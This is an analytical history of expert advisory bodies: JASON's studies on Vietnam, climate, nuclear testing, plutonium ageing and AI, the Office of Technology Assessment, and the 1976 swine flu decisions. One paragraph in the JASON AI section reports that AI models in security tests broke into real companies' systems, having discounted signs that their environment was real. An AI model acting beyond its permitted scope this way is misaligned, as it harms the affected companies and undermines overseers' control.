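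Further meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and much of the argument has been about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins and other molecules may make useful drugs and cannot reproduce, so a broad ban would give up real benefits. Some chemists consider the danger too speculative to restrict work that is so far from producing a living cell. The precaution disrupts far less research than the one in 1974, when laboratories had to halt experiments they were ready to do. But it is harder to check whether this precaution is necessary, because the decisive test would require someone to build a mirror bacterium. With recombinant DNA, biologists could start with a feeble strain and relax the rules step by step as they learned more.

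## Case history: JASON, advice given to government in private

JASON works mostly in private, whereas reporters attended the Asilomar conference and its sessions were taped. JASON gives its report to the agency that paid for the study. The government classifies about half of its work, and outsiders see the rest only if someone releases it.

JASON's founders were mostly physicists who wanted a new generation to do for defence what scientists had done in the Second World War. It has between 30 and 60 members, and theoretical physicists still outnumber the biologists, chemists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Current members choose the new ones. Members' security clearances let them see weapons data that most academics cannot, and few depend on JASON for a living because they have university posts. Typically an agency poses a question, officials and outside specialists brief the members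 in early summer, and a small group then works on the problem for some weeks and writes a report. A non-profit organisation, currently the MITRE Corporation, handles the contract.

### Losing sponsors

In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to pick three new members of JASON. JASON refused, and DARPA, which had also channeled other agencies' money to the group, cut its ties. A more senior Pentagon office eventually took over the funding.

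That arrangement ended in 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* reports that the news came out in April, when a congressman raised it at a hearing. The Pentagon told reporters that it no longer needed the advice. Russell Hemley, who headed JASON, replied that other agencies did, according to the public radio station WAMC. One of them was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear warheads. It kept JASON going with eight months of funding for three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019).

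In December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to take JASON back. A year later, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon had then requested no money for the group, so the House had added $3 million. By the time of that report, the Pentagon had agreed to keep JASON and was preparing to seek bids for a contract that Levinson valued at about $50 million in *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*. JASON is still working and finished a study for the NNSA in March 2026.

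### Two studies from the Vietnam War

In the spring of 1966 Freeman Dyson, a physicist and JASON member, heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, Dyson and three colleagues were so appalled that they began their own study. There was some reason to worry. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* notes that war games at the RAND Corporation had suggested nuclear weapons might help the American side.

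In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues asked what the military consequences would be if the United States used such weapons. They left out moral objections and based their argument on the targets each side presented. Nuclear weapons would be of little use against a widely dispersed enemy. American troops depended on large bases, so they had far more to lose if the Soviet Union or China supplied the guerrillas with nuclear weapons. An appendix worked through attacks on the helicopter park at An Khe and the harbour at Da Nang. In the worst case, American fighting capability in Vietnam would be "essentially annihilated". Dyson and his colleagues saw "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost" in using the weapons, as quoted in Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*.

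The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but that doesn't show that the study was right or that it was the reason. The evidence for its influence is the recollections of people close to the work. Seymour Deitchman, a defence consultant, said that as far as he knew, talk of using the weapons stopped after the report. Gordon MacDonald, a JASON member and an executive at the institute that then administered the group, recalled three decades later, in 1998, that the report had a major effect on President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Johnson and McNamara may already have been reluctant to use the weapons.

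Steven Weinberg, one of the four authors, later admitted that the conclusions were largely what they had expected, and that he would not have helped otherwise. The assessment was therefore written by four people who already opposed the idea, though this wasn't capture, because nobody's money or position depended on the answer. The argument from targets is still good, and readers can check it without trusting the authors. Few people could do so before 2003, because the Pentagon took 19 years to answer a freedom of information request.

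JASON scientists also studied the flow of men and supplies from North Vietnam to the South in 1966. Dyson attributed this work to an offshoot called JASON East. The scientists concluded that bombing the North had no measurable effect on its ability to support the war, and proposed a barrier across the supply routes instead. Aircraft would scatter small mines, along with sensors that would detect sound and vibration and radio signals to aircraft overhead. Other aircraft would then attack whatever had set off the sensors. The scientists expected the North Vietnamese to find ways around each version of the barrier, so its designers would have to keep improving it.

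McNamara approved the idea within weeks. The military began but never finished a fortified line near the border, and it ran the airborne system over the trails in Laos until the war's last phase. The scientists had offered the barrier as a replacement for bombing the North, but the bombing continued alongside it, and several of them objected. At one point the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than intelligence analysts thought North Vietnam owned, yet supplies kept arriving. Most historians accept the scientists' judgment about the bombing, but the scientists were too hopeful about the barrier. The leak of the Pentagon Papers in 1971 made their role public. Protesters turned on JASON members, including some who opposed the war, and MacDonald's garage was burned down.

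### Carbon dioxide

Some members left JASON over Vietnam, and others turned to unclassified work for the Energy Department. MacDonald led a study, finished in April 1979, of how rising carbon dioxide would affect the climate. The group calculated that if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4.3 per cent a year, atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by about 2035. Slower growth would delay the doubling to between 2040 and 2060. A doubling would raise the average temperature by 2 to 3°C and warm the poles by 10 to 12°C.

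JASON estimated the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide fairly well, but it predicted future demand for coal and oil, and therefore the date of the doubling, rather badly. The current central estimate of the warming is about 3°C, at the top of JASON's range. Emissions from fossil fuels have grown by only about 1.5 per cent a year since 1979. The concentration of carbon dioxide is now about 50 per cent higher than before industrialisation, and at its present rate of increase it would reach double the pre-industrial level around 2070. The 2035 date was not strictly wrong, because it was conditional on a growth rate that did not last, but JASON's slower scenarios also look too fast.

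The White House science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences for a second opinion. A panel led by Jule Charney broadly agreed within months, but emissions policy did not change. The check was easy because the work was open.

### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

By 1995 the United States had stopped nuclear test explosions and was negotiating a treaty to ban them. Some officials wanted the treaty to allow small tests, with yields of up to 500 tons of TNT. The Energy Department asked JASON what the weapons programme would lose without them. The physicist Sidney Drell chaired the panel, which included veteran weapons designers from the government's laboratories. The panel judged that the country could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. It also judged that small tests would be useful mainly if they continued indefinitely, so a last few before a treaty would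 add little.

The panel's summary is dated 3 August 1995. On 11 August President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on test explosions of any size. The timing suggests that the panel's advice influenced his decision, although he also had assurances from the laboratory directors. Defense News, drawing on a 2006 book about JASON, lists the group's push for the test-ban treaty among its major contributions. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate refused to ratify it in 1999. The full report remained classified, so outsiders could read the panel's conclusions but not check them against the weapons data.

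The next dispute was about how long plutonium pits last. A pit is the core that sets off a thermonuclear weapon, and radioactive decay slowly damages its metal. Its lifetime ends when ageing has reduced the weapon's performance margin too far. The usual estimate had been 45 to 60 years. In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' research and found that most types would last at least 100 years, which helped members of Congress who opposed a large new pit factory.

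Then, in a November 2019 letter, JASON urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while it studied ageing further, Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex* reported. The letter went to the NNSA, which wanted to make new pits and had rescued JASON with a contract five months earlier. This was a clear conflict of interest, but it may not have affected the advice, since a cautious scientist could reasonably want a spare factory before knowing whether it was needed.

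Later evidence counts somewhat against capture. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a study ordered by Congress, found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the effects seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". The NNSA would not have chosen to publicise this. In July it released the summary, already marked unclassified, with the findings blacked out under an exemption meant for internal deliberations. It released the blacked-out text in August, after pressure from campaigners.

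Both sides then cited the report in support of their case. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) calls it a reason to doubt that new pits are urgent. But *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) points out that JASON also recommended establishing the ability to make pits in case ageing becomes a problem. Building that ability will cost more than $30 billion. The campaigners are right to doubt that ageing makes new pits urgent, but they go too far when they treat a finding about present performance as a guarantee about the future. JASON reported that some ageing effects had appeared in tests since 2010, and it expects updated assessments by 2030. Most of the pits are less than 50 years old, so nobody can yet confirm by observation that they will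 last 100 years.

### Artificial intelligence in 2017

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON whether anyone had made the breakthroughs needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted. JASON's members were not specialists in AI, so they relied on 17 briefers. Nine came from universities, seven from government and one, Peter Norvig, from Google.

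JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) defined AGI as the attempt to build machines that can do any task a human might do, and treated it as a small and slow part of AI. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, was making revolutionary progress, but only in one domain at a time. JASON thought that it might affect AGI "only modestly" and saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". It advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest and to favour tools that assist people. It wrote that, to most computer scientists, claims that AI threatened human existence seemed "at best uninformed".

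JASON was wrong about where deep learning would lead. By late 2026 descendants of the networks it described were working across many domains at once. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that one model scored 74.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning in many disciplines, and matched or beat human professionals on 41.3 per cent of a set of paid freelance projects. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. These systems still can't do everything a person can, so AGI in JASON's sense has not arrived. But deep learning, which JASON thought might affect AGI only modestly, is driving the revolution that JASON saw no signs of, and that revolution is well under way.

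JASON's own report contained much of what it needed to foresee the effect of scale. JASON explained that networks became more accurate as the networks, the data and the computing power all grew together, and that computing power was the main limit. It put a typical training run at between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, a ceiling 100,000 times higher than JASON's top figure. JASON did not ask what would happen if someone trained networks on that scale. It expected deep learning to become one component of more complicated hybrid systems. However, very few experts in 2016 foresaw what scale alone would do, and the main design behind today's language models did not appear until five months after the report.

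The remark about existential threats had weaker support. JASON cited a panel of AI researchers who saw no imminent danger, but no survey of computer scientists. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who briefed JASON, was among the best-known researchers who took the danger seriously, but the passage doesn't mention his view. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* then overstated JASON's judgment. This report doesn't count that judgment as a false reassurance, because no such catastrophe has followed, but it relied on a forecast of slow progress that proved wrong.

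JASON did much better on reliability. It judged deep learning weak on qualities such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability, because a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can work out from them how it will respond to every possible input. In one example, a network identified a picture of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like noise, it identified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON urged the Pentagon to help turn AI into an engineering discipline and to test systems beyond the conditions their makers expected.

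That is still good advice. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. JASON was less accurate about the consequences. It thought poor reliability could block military use, especially in lethal systems. Yet an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours this year, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

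It is hard to tell whether the Pentagon followed the 2017 advice, because it was already planning to invest in autonomous systems and in teams of people and machines, which is roughly what JASON recommended.

### Independence and secrecy

JASON's independence was most clearly valuable when it told sponsors things they did not want to hear. Four members could study an idea they found appalling and tell the Pentagon it was useless. The 2026 panel could report that plutonium pits age slowly to an agency that was asking for billions of dollars to replace them. Members' university posts and the group's control over its membership made this easier, but they did not protect its funding, which twice depended on other parts of the government stepping in. A group that chooses its own members also tends to keep choosing the same kind of expert. That worked well for plutonium, where physicists are the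 right people to ask, but for AI it meant that people outside the field summarised what mostly academic briefers told them, just as the leading work was moving into companies.

The studies of testing and pits had to be secret because they relied on classified weapons data. Secrecy may also have let the Vietnam authors write more bluntly. But it kept critics from correcting the reports while decisions were still open, and made it hard for the authors to object in public when officials used only part of their advice. The carbon dioxide and AI studies needed no secret data. The carbon dioxide study got a prompt second opinion, but the Pentagon does not seem to have sought one on AGI.

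These studies can't show how often JASON was right, because they are not a fair sample of its reports. The Vietnam nuclear study became public because campaigners asked for it, the barrier study because someone leaked it, and others because a sponsor was willing to publish them. Suppose, using invented figures, that JASON wrote 200 reports and 140 were right. If a quarter of the correct reports became public but only a tenth of the mistaken ones, readers would see 35 correct reports and 6 mistaken ones, and JASON would appear to be right 85 per cent of the time instead of 70. Leaks of embarrassing reports would lower the apparent success rate, and nobody outside the government knows which effect is larger.

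## Case history: the US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

JASON answered to the agencies that paid for its studies. Congress had no comparable group of its own in the 1960s, and some members resented not having one. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that congressional committees had to judge research programmes on the testimony of "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the possible benefits and harms of new technologies.

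### From request to report

A study usually began with a conversation between OTA's staff and a congressional committee's staff. Only a committee chair, OTA's board or its director could formally start one, though in practice the chair and the committee's senior member from the other party usually asked together. The director then took a proposal to the board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. If the board agreed, OTA's analysts set up an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board had to authorise the report's release. A full assessment took one to two years.

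The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did not ask the panel to agree. Its own publication, *The OTA Legacy*, says the staff sought a wide range of views and took sole responsibility for the conclusions. OTA therefore avoided the kind of last-minute vote that ended the Asilomar conference. The analysts also gave Congress options without recommending one, which kept their risk judgments separate from the decision about what to do.

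OTA produced about 750 studies in 23 years, including background papers and case studies. From 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143, but temporary appointments brought the number of people working there to about 200 at the end. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year sat on its panels or came to its workshops.

OTA's reputation for fairness took years to build. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's senior Republican had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), which argues for reviving OTA, credits the recovery to two changes. The board stopped choosing staff and panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept out of partisan fights.

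### Missile defence and its software

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon began a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative. The next year OTA published a background paper on the idea by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter thought the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence too remote for the public or the government to rely on. The Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads, so a shield that stopped 95 per cent of them would have let 500 through.

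The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons sent it to three reviewers, who commended it, and he refused to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence and that some of OTA's staff wanted to discredit SDI. But Heritage's analysts praised OTA's independence and thought its quality controls were as careful as those of Congress's other agencies.

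*SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) examined the software that the proposed missile defense system would need. The software would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war that nobody could rehearse. The report found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It explained "significant" only as large enough to take seriously, which is harder to dispute than a number would have been.

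The United States never built the shield, so nobody can check that forecast directly, and the evidence from smaller systems is mixed. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown with every hour. Testing had not revealed the fault because nobody had expected crews to run the system for so long. OTA's analysts had feared this sort of failure. In 2024, however, Israeli and American crews shot down many of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel. Those missiles carried conventional warheads, against which even a defence that lets some through is worth having. Carter's narrower judgment has held for forty years, since no country has a near-perfect defence against a large nuclear attack.

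Congress kept funding SDI, though with less money than Reagan asked for, and it might well have done the same without OTA. The Clinton administration gave up the space-based shield in 1993. In 2025, President Trump returned to the idea of putting interceptors in orbit.

Some Republicans never stopped resenting the office. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA had been obsessed with proving the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) wrong. But Curt Weldon, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, told the House in 1995 that much of the case for adding $800 million to missile defence had come from OTA's studies, including one on the spread of missiles. His remark, which appears in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), is evidence against the view that OTA was trying to end missile defence.

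### Lie detectors

The OTA judgment that most clearly matched a later law concerned the polygraph, a machine that records a person's pulse, breathing and sweating during questioning. In *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), OTA reviewed the research and found some support for testing suspects in a particular crime, but very little for screening employees or job applicants. On average across ten field studies, mostly of criminal suspects, examiners correctly identified 86 per cent of the guilty and wrongly classed 19 per cent of the innocent as deceptive.

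If the test worked equally well in screening and 20 of 1,000 applicants were thieves, the examiner would catch about 17 of them and accuse about 187 honest people. Most of the positive results would be false, as with the hundred suspected hazards.

In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, but still allowed tests in investigations of specific losses. The law followed the distinction OTA had drawn, although unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the law. Congress exempted the government, where the argument about rare offenders applies even more strongly because spies are rarer than thieves. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In 2003 a National Academies panel concluded that the test was not accurate enough for security screening of federal employees, which supported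 the judgment OTA had made twenty years earlier.

### Engineered organisms

OTA's first large study of genetic engineering, *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, appeared in 1981, after the NIH had relaxed most of its laboratory rules. The next dispute was about releasing altered organisms outdoors. Lawsuits delayed the first authorised American test, of bacteria meant to protect strawberries from frost, until 1987.

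OTA's *Field-Testing Engineered Organisms* (1988) judged that the small trials then planned were unlikely to cause environmental problems that would spread widely or be hard to control. It was less sure about commercial use over large areas. Thousands of trials have followed without a known environmental disaster, so the reassurance was sound for the tests it covered. The doubts about scale were sensible too. In 2003, a grass engineered to survive weedkiller escaped from test plots of about 160 hectares in Oregon, and it has been hard to get rid of. Weedkiller-resistant weeds have also spread across much of the country because farmers sprayed resistant crops heavily, not because a gene escaped.

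Congress passed no general law on releases of genetically engineered organisms. It left regulation to three agencies, which applied existing statutes under a 1986 White House plan, so OTA's analysis had little effect on legislation. The analysis may have helped persuade members that no new law was needed, which would count as influence, but a decision not to legislate leaves little evidence of its causes.

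### Factories, files and artificial intelligence

In the early 1980s, when many people feared that robots would cause mass unemployment, OTA's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) forecast that automation was unlikely to raise national unemployment much in the near term but could worsen it in the industrial states of the Midwest and Northeast. National unemployment fell from 7.5 per cent in 1984 to 5.3 per cent in 1989. The large loss of factory jobs came after 2000, well beyond the period OTA was discussing, and economists still argue over how much was due to machines and how much to imports. OTA published two more studies of displaced workers in 1986. In 1988 Congress expanded retraining and required large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs.

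The office's most useful work on computing was its criticism of existing law. Its analysts warned in 1986 that federal agencies were comparing one another's computer files so freely that they were creating a national database on most Americans, though no one had decided to build one. In 1988 Congress passed a law that regulated this matching but did not end it.

*Information Technology R&D* (1985) included artificial intelligence as one of four case studies. OTA's analysts treated it mainly as a matter of research funding and competition with Japan, so the report contains few judgments about AI's risks to evaluate.

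These few reports make OTA look good, but they are not a random sample. They are among the reports people remember, partly because a law or a dispute followed. Tributes to the office are even weaker evidence. Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired its board, told the House in a 1995 farewell to the office that OTA's studies between 1985 and 1990 had made clear that the collapse of centrally planned economies was inevitable. He was speaking after the Soviet Union had fallen, so hindsight bias is likely.

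The office's judgments of risk could be scored fairly, because the staff who closed it put all 755 of its reports on a set of CD-ROMs. If someone drew 50 of them at random and found that 40 were right about the risk, the estimated accuracy would be 80 per cent, give or take 11 points. The reports would be hard to mark, because analysts who lay out options often make no prediction specific enough to check. JASON's record can't be scored this way because half of it is secret.

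### Why Congress closed it

Republicans, who had promised to shrink the government, won both chambers of Congress in November 1994. In December the Republican senators voted to recommend abolishing OTA. Connie Mack, who had helped write that proposal, then became chairman of the Senate subcommittee that set the office's budget.

Ron Packard's House subcommittee removed OTA's funding. Houghton proposed an amendment to restore most of it with money from the Library of Congress, and the House voted on it three times within twelve hours. It passed, then failed by one vote when the presiding officer closed the voting while two supporters were running down the aisle, then passed again. The Senate voted for closure. A last attempt to save the office failed on a tie vote in the committee that reconciled the two bills. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after issuing 61 reports in its final year, more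 than in any other.

Critics made three main charges, of which the best founded was that OTA worked too slowly. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee, thought that too many reports arrived after Congress had decided. Defenders such as George Brown, a Democrat on the board, replied that careful analysis takes time. Many of the questions did come before Congress again: OTA reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. But a member who had to vote in the spring of 1976 could not use a report due that autumn.

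The charge that OTA duplicated other bodies' work has held up worst. Packard praised OTA's work but insisted that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office) could do the same work. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had produced 16 by April 2020. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year, although many were shorter than a full assessment. Congress also used the National Academies more at first, but its use soon returned to the earlier level.

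It is harder to tell whether the office was biased. The journalist Donald Lambro complained in 1980 that it concentrated on Kennedy's favourite subjects and reached conclusions he liked. Until January 1995, Democrats controlled the House and its committees, which could request studies, so the choice of topics probably leaned their way even if the analysis was fair. But Republican senators who had served on the board, including Orrin Hatch, Charles Grassley and Ted Stevens, fought to keep the office. They had seen its work closely, though they may also have grown attached to it.

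Most of these complaints were more than ten years old, so they don't fully explain why Congress closed the office when it did. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) itself said the decision was symbolic, because abolishing an agency one-twentieth the size of GAO showed that Congress would cut its own budget. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the office closed because too few members had ever used it. OTA served between 30 and 60 committees and subcommittees a year, but its clients were chairs and senior members. A newly elected representative could not request a study and had little to lose by voting to close the office.

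### Successors

By 1995 Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Community had copied or adapted OTA's approach. The Danish board went furthest in involving the public. Its panels of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote the conclusions themselves, which answered a criticism some American scholars had made of OTA. Even so, Denmark's parliament stopped funding the board in 2011, as Congress had done with OTA in 1995, and the board carried on as a private foundation.

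In Washington, GAO took over the task. Congress first provided up to $500,000 for a pilot project, and in 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO set up an office for science and technology with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, some of them unfinished. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title. Like OTA, GAO describes policy options. But it is mainly an auditor, and its total workforce is shrinking. The budget request would leave it 10 per cent smaller than in late 2024.

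GAO's technology office also has no law of its own to protect it. *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (NSCEB, 2026), a fact sheet from a congressional commission on biotechnology, describes a draft bill that would establish the office in law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. In July the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the bill.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so reviving the office would take only money and a new board. The House came closest in 2019, when it approved $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. That September, Democrats and a Republican senator introduced a bill that would have let any member request a study (Martin, 2019, *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*). Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat and the most persistent campaigner, asked for the $6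 million again in 2024 and suggested a follow-up study in case the request was refused (Takano, 2024). In May 2025, 34 House Democrats repeated the request (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025).

Takano and three other Democrats introduced the latest bill, H.R. 10946, on 29 October 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would set up a Congressional Office of Technology, staffed partly by scientists and engineers on leave from their jobs for up to a year. Will (2026) points out in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill specifies no funding and that Congress had about two months left to pass it.

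The bill would require the office to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that OTA was slow. But an office that worked at that speed would be much more like the Congressional Research Service, and that would revive the old complaint about duplication. Takano also wants the office to give members feedback on legislation, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). That feedback would make the office more useful when members vote, but it would also draw its staff closer to the partisan fights that Gibbons spent years keeping OTA out of.

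## Public inquiries: swine flu in 1976 and mad cow disease, two opposite errors

Nobody has gone back through OTA's 755 reports to check whether its judgments were right. Committees get a much closer examination when their advice goes wrong in public and a government commissions an inquiry into why. In 1976 American experts raised a false alarm when they advised vaccinating the whole country against an influenza pandemic that never came. In 1989 British experts made the opposite error when they judged that a new cattle disease was most unlikely to harm people. It has since killed 178 people in the UK.

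Joseph Califano, who became US health secretary in January 1977, commissioned a study of the swine flu vaccination programme from two Harvard professors, a scholar of the presidency and a physician. He asked them to draw lessons rather than assign blame. For *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed events from files and interviews, offered every witness confidentiality and tried to get at least three accounts of each meeting. In Britain, a senior judge, Lord Phillips, led a public inquiry into mad cow disease that opened in March 1998. He published its report in 16 volumes in October 2000 and put the evidence online (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024).

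### Fort Dix and the unspoken odds

In January 1976 many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infections, found swine flu in him and three others. Doctors eventually confirmed thirteen cases, and blood samples suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus.

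This worried specialists because they believed a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and because few people under 50 had any immunity to this type of virus. But doctors looked for cases around the camp, at other bases and abroad, and by March they had found only cases they could trace to pigs.

On 10 March David Sencer, CDC's director, put the problem to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a group of outside experts that he largely controlled. Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in eggs and needed an answer quickly. By mid-afternoon the members agreed that a pandemic was possible and that there should be enough vaccine for everyone. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who attended as a guest, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, as they later told Neustadt and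 Fineberg. Nobody asked for or offered a figure at the meeting, because they regarded such numbers as personal hunches.

The members recalled these odds after the pandemic had not come, when people tend to remember having doubted it. Even if their original estimates were twice as high, most of the committee still thought there would probably be no pandemic.

That doubt disappeared within five days. In a memorandum to his superiors, Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioned 1918. David Mathews, the health secretary, asked an official for the probability and was told it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean that it was above zero, which was reason enough to act, since no politician could tell voters after a disaster that he had done nothing because the odds were only 2 or 5 per cent. On the same day he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would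 return and that projections showed it killing a million Americans, though the committee had made no such projection. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some members may have had separate probabilities in mind for the virus spreading and for its being severe. If the chance of spread was 2 per cent, and the chance of a spreading virus being severe was also 2 per cent, the chance of a severe epidemic was one in 2,500.

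President Ford wanted to hear from the scientists himself, so on 24 March he asked a group of them for a show of hands, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, nobody raised any, even after he offered to see doubters alone in his office. Many of the scientists thought that he had already decided and that they were there for show. Sencer had phoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak. Another later regretted not telling the president to wait until the threat was real. This comes close to *groupthink*, in which members agree because they do not voice or seek objections, but officials had also picked the group. They did not invite Russell Alexander, the committee's most cautious member.

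Professional ambitions may have influenced the advice, though money does not seem to have. Kilbourne wanted the country to see the value of preventive medicine. Reuel Stallones, another member, recalled a chance to "strike a blow for epidemiology", which he thought got too little credit compared with molecular biology. These ambitions were a mild form of capture, and they pushed towards alarm.

### Making the vaccine and using it

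At the March meeting Alexander asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to people. He asked so mildly that some colleagues barely remembered the question, and nobody answered it. The members agreed that the vaccine must be produced and that officials should plan how to administer it. Sencer's memorandum then presented manufacture and mass vaccination as one choice, "go or no go", and Ford's staff saw no reason to have him decide on them separately.

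CDC's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling the vaccine. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to develop immunity, whereas infection causes illness in days. The staff estimated that a pandemic would be widespread in less than two months and that vaccinating the country would take two to three. In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and supported the programme in March, proposed training local volunteers who could vaccinate an area in a day or two. One state health commissioner later said that his state could have completed its vaccinations in six weeks. Neustadt and Fineberg found only one written staff study of the question, and it relied on doubtful assumptions, such as that emergency clinics would close on Sundays.

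Under the cost-loss rule, buying the vaccine and injecting it are separate decisions. Buying it was expected to cost about $100 million. If a pandemic would kill 30,000 Americans, near the lower estimates for the one in 1968, and vaccinating people beforehand would save half of them, then at a 2 per cent probability of a pandemic the purchase would save 300 lives on average, at about $330,000 each. At 20 per cent it would save 3,000, at about $33,000 each. The purchase was reasonable, especially since nobody could rule out a pandemic worse than the one in 1968.

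Injections began on 1 October, after insurers refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress agreed that the government would take on claims against them. More than 40 million people were vaccinated in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Then a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. More reports followed, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme. CDC's early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, at about one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per 2 million. For 40 million people, that is about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

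At the same rates, vaccinating 200 million people, as the government first intended, would have led to about 1,900 cases and 100 deaths. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone in advance would have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 100 in 15,000, or about 0.7 per cent. If a stockpile, used promptly, would have saved 10,000 of the 15,000 people whom advance vaccination would save in a pandemic, vaccinating in advance would save only 5,000 more. The threshold would then rise to 2 per cent, the bottom of the members' range in March. The chance had almost certainly fallen by October, because the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak.

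The government had no way of taking that decline into account. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed, and Theodore Cooper, the department's senior doctor, correctly told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg observe, a probability given only as "unknown" could not be lowered.

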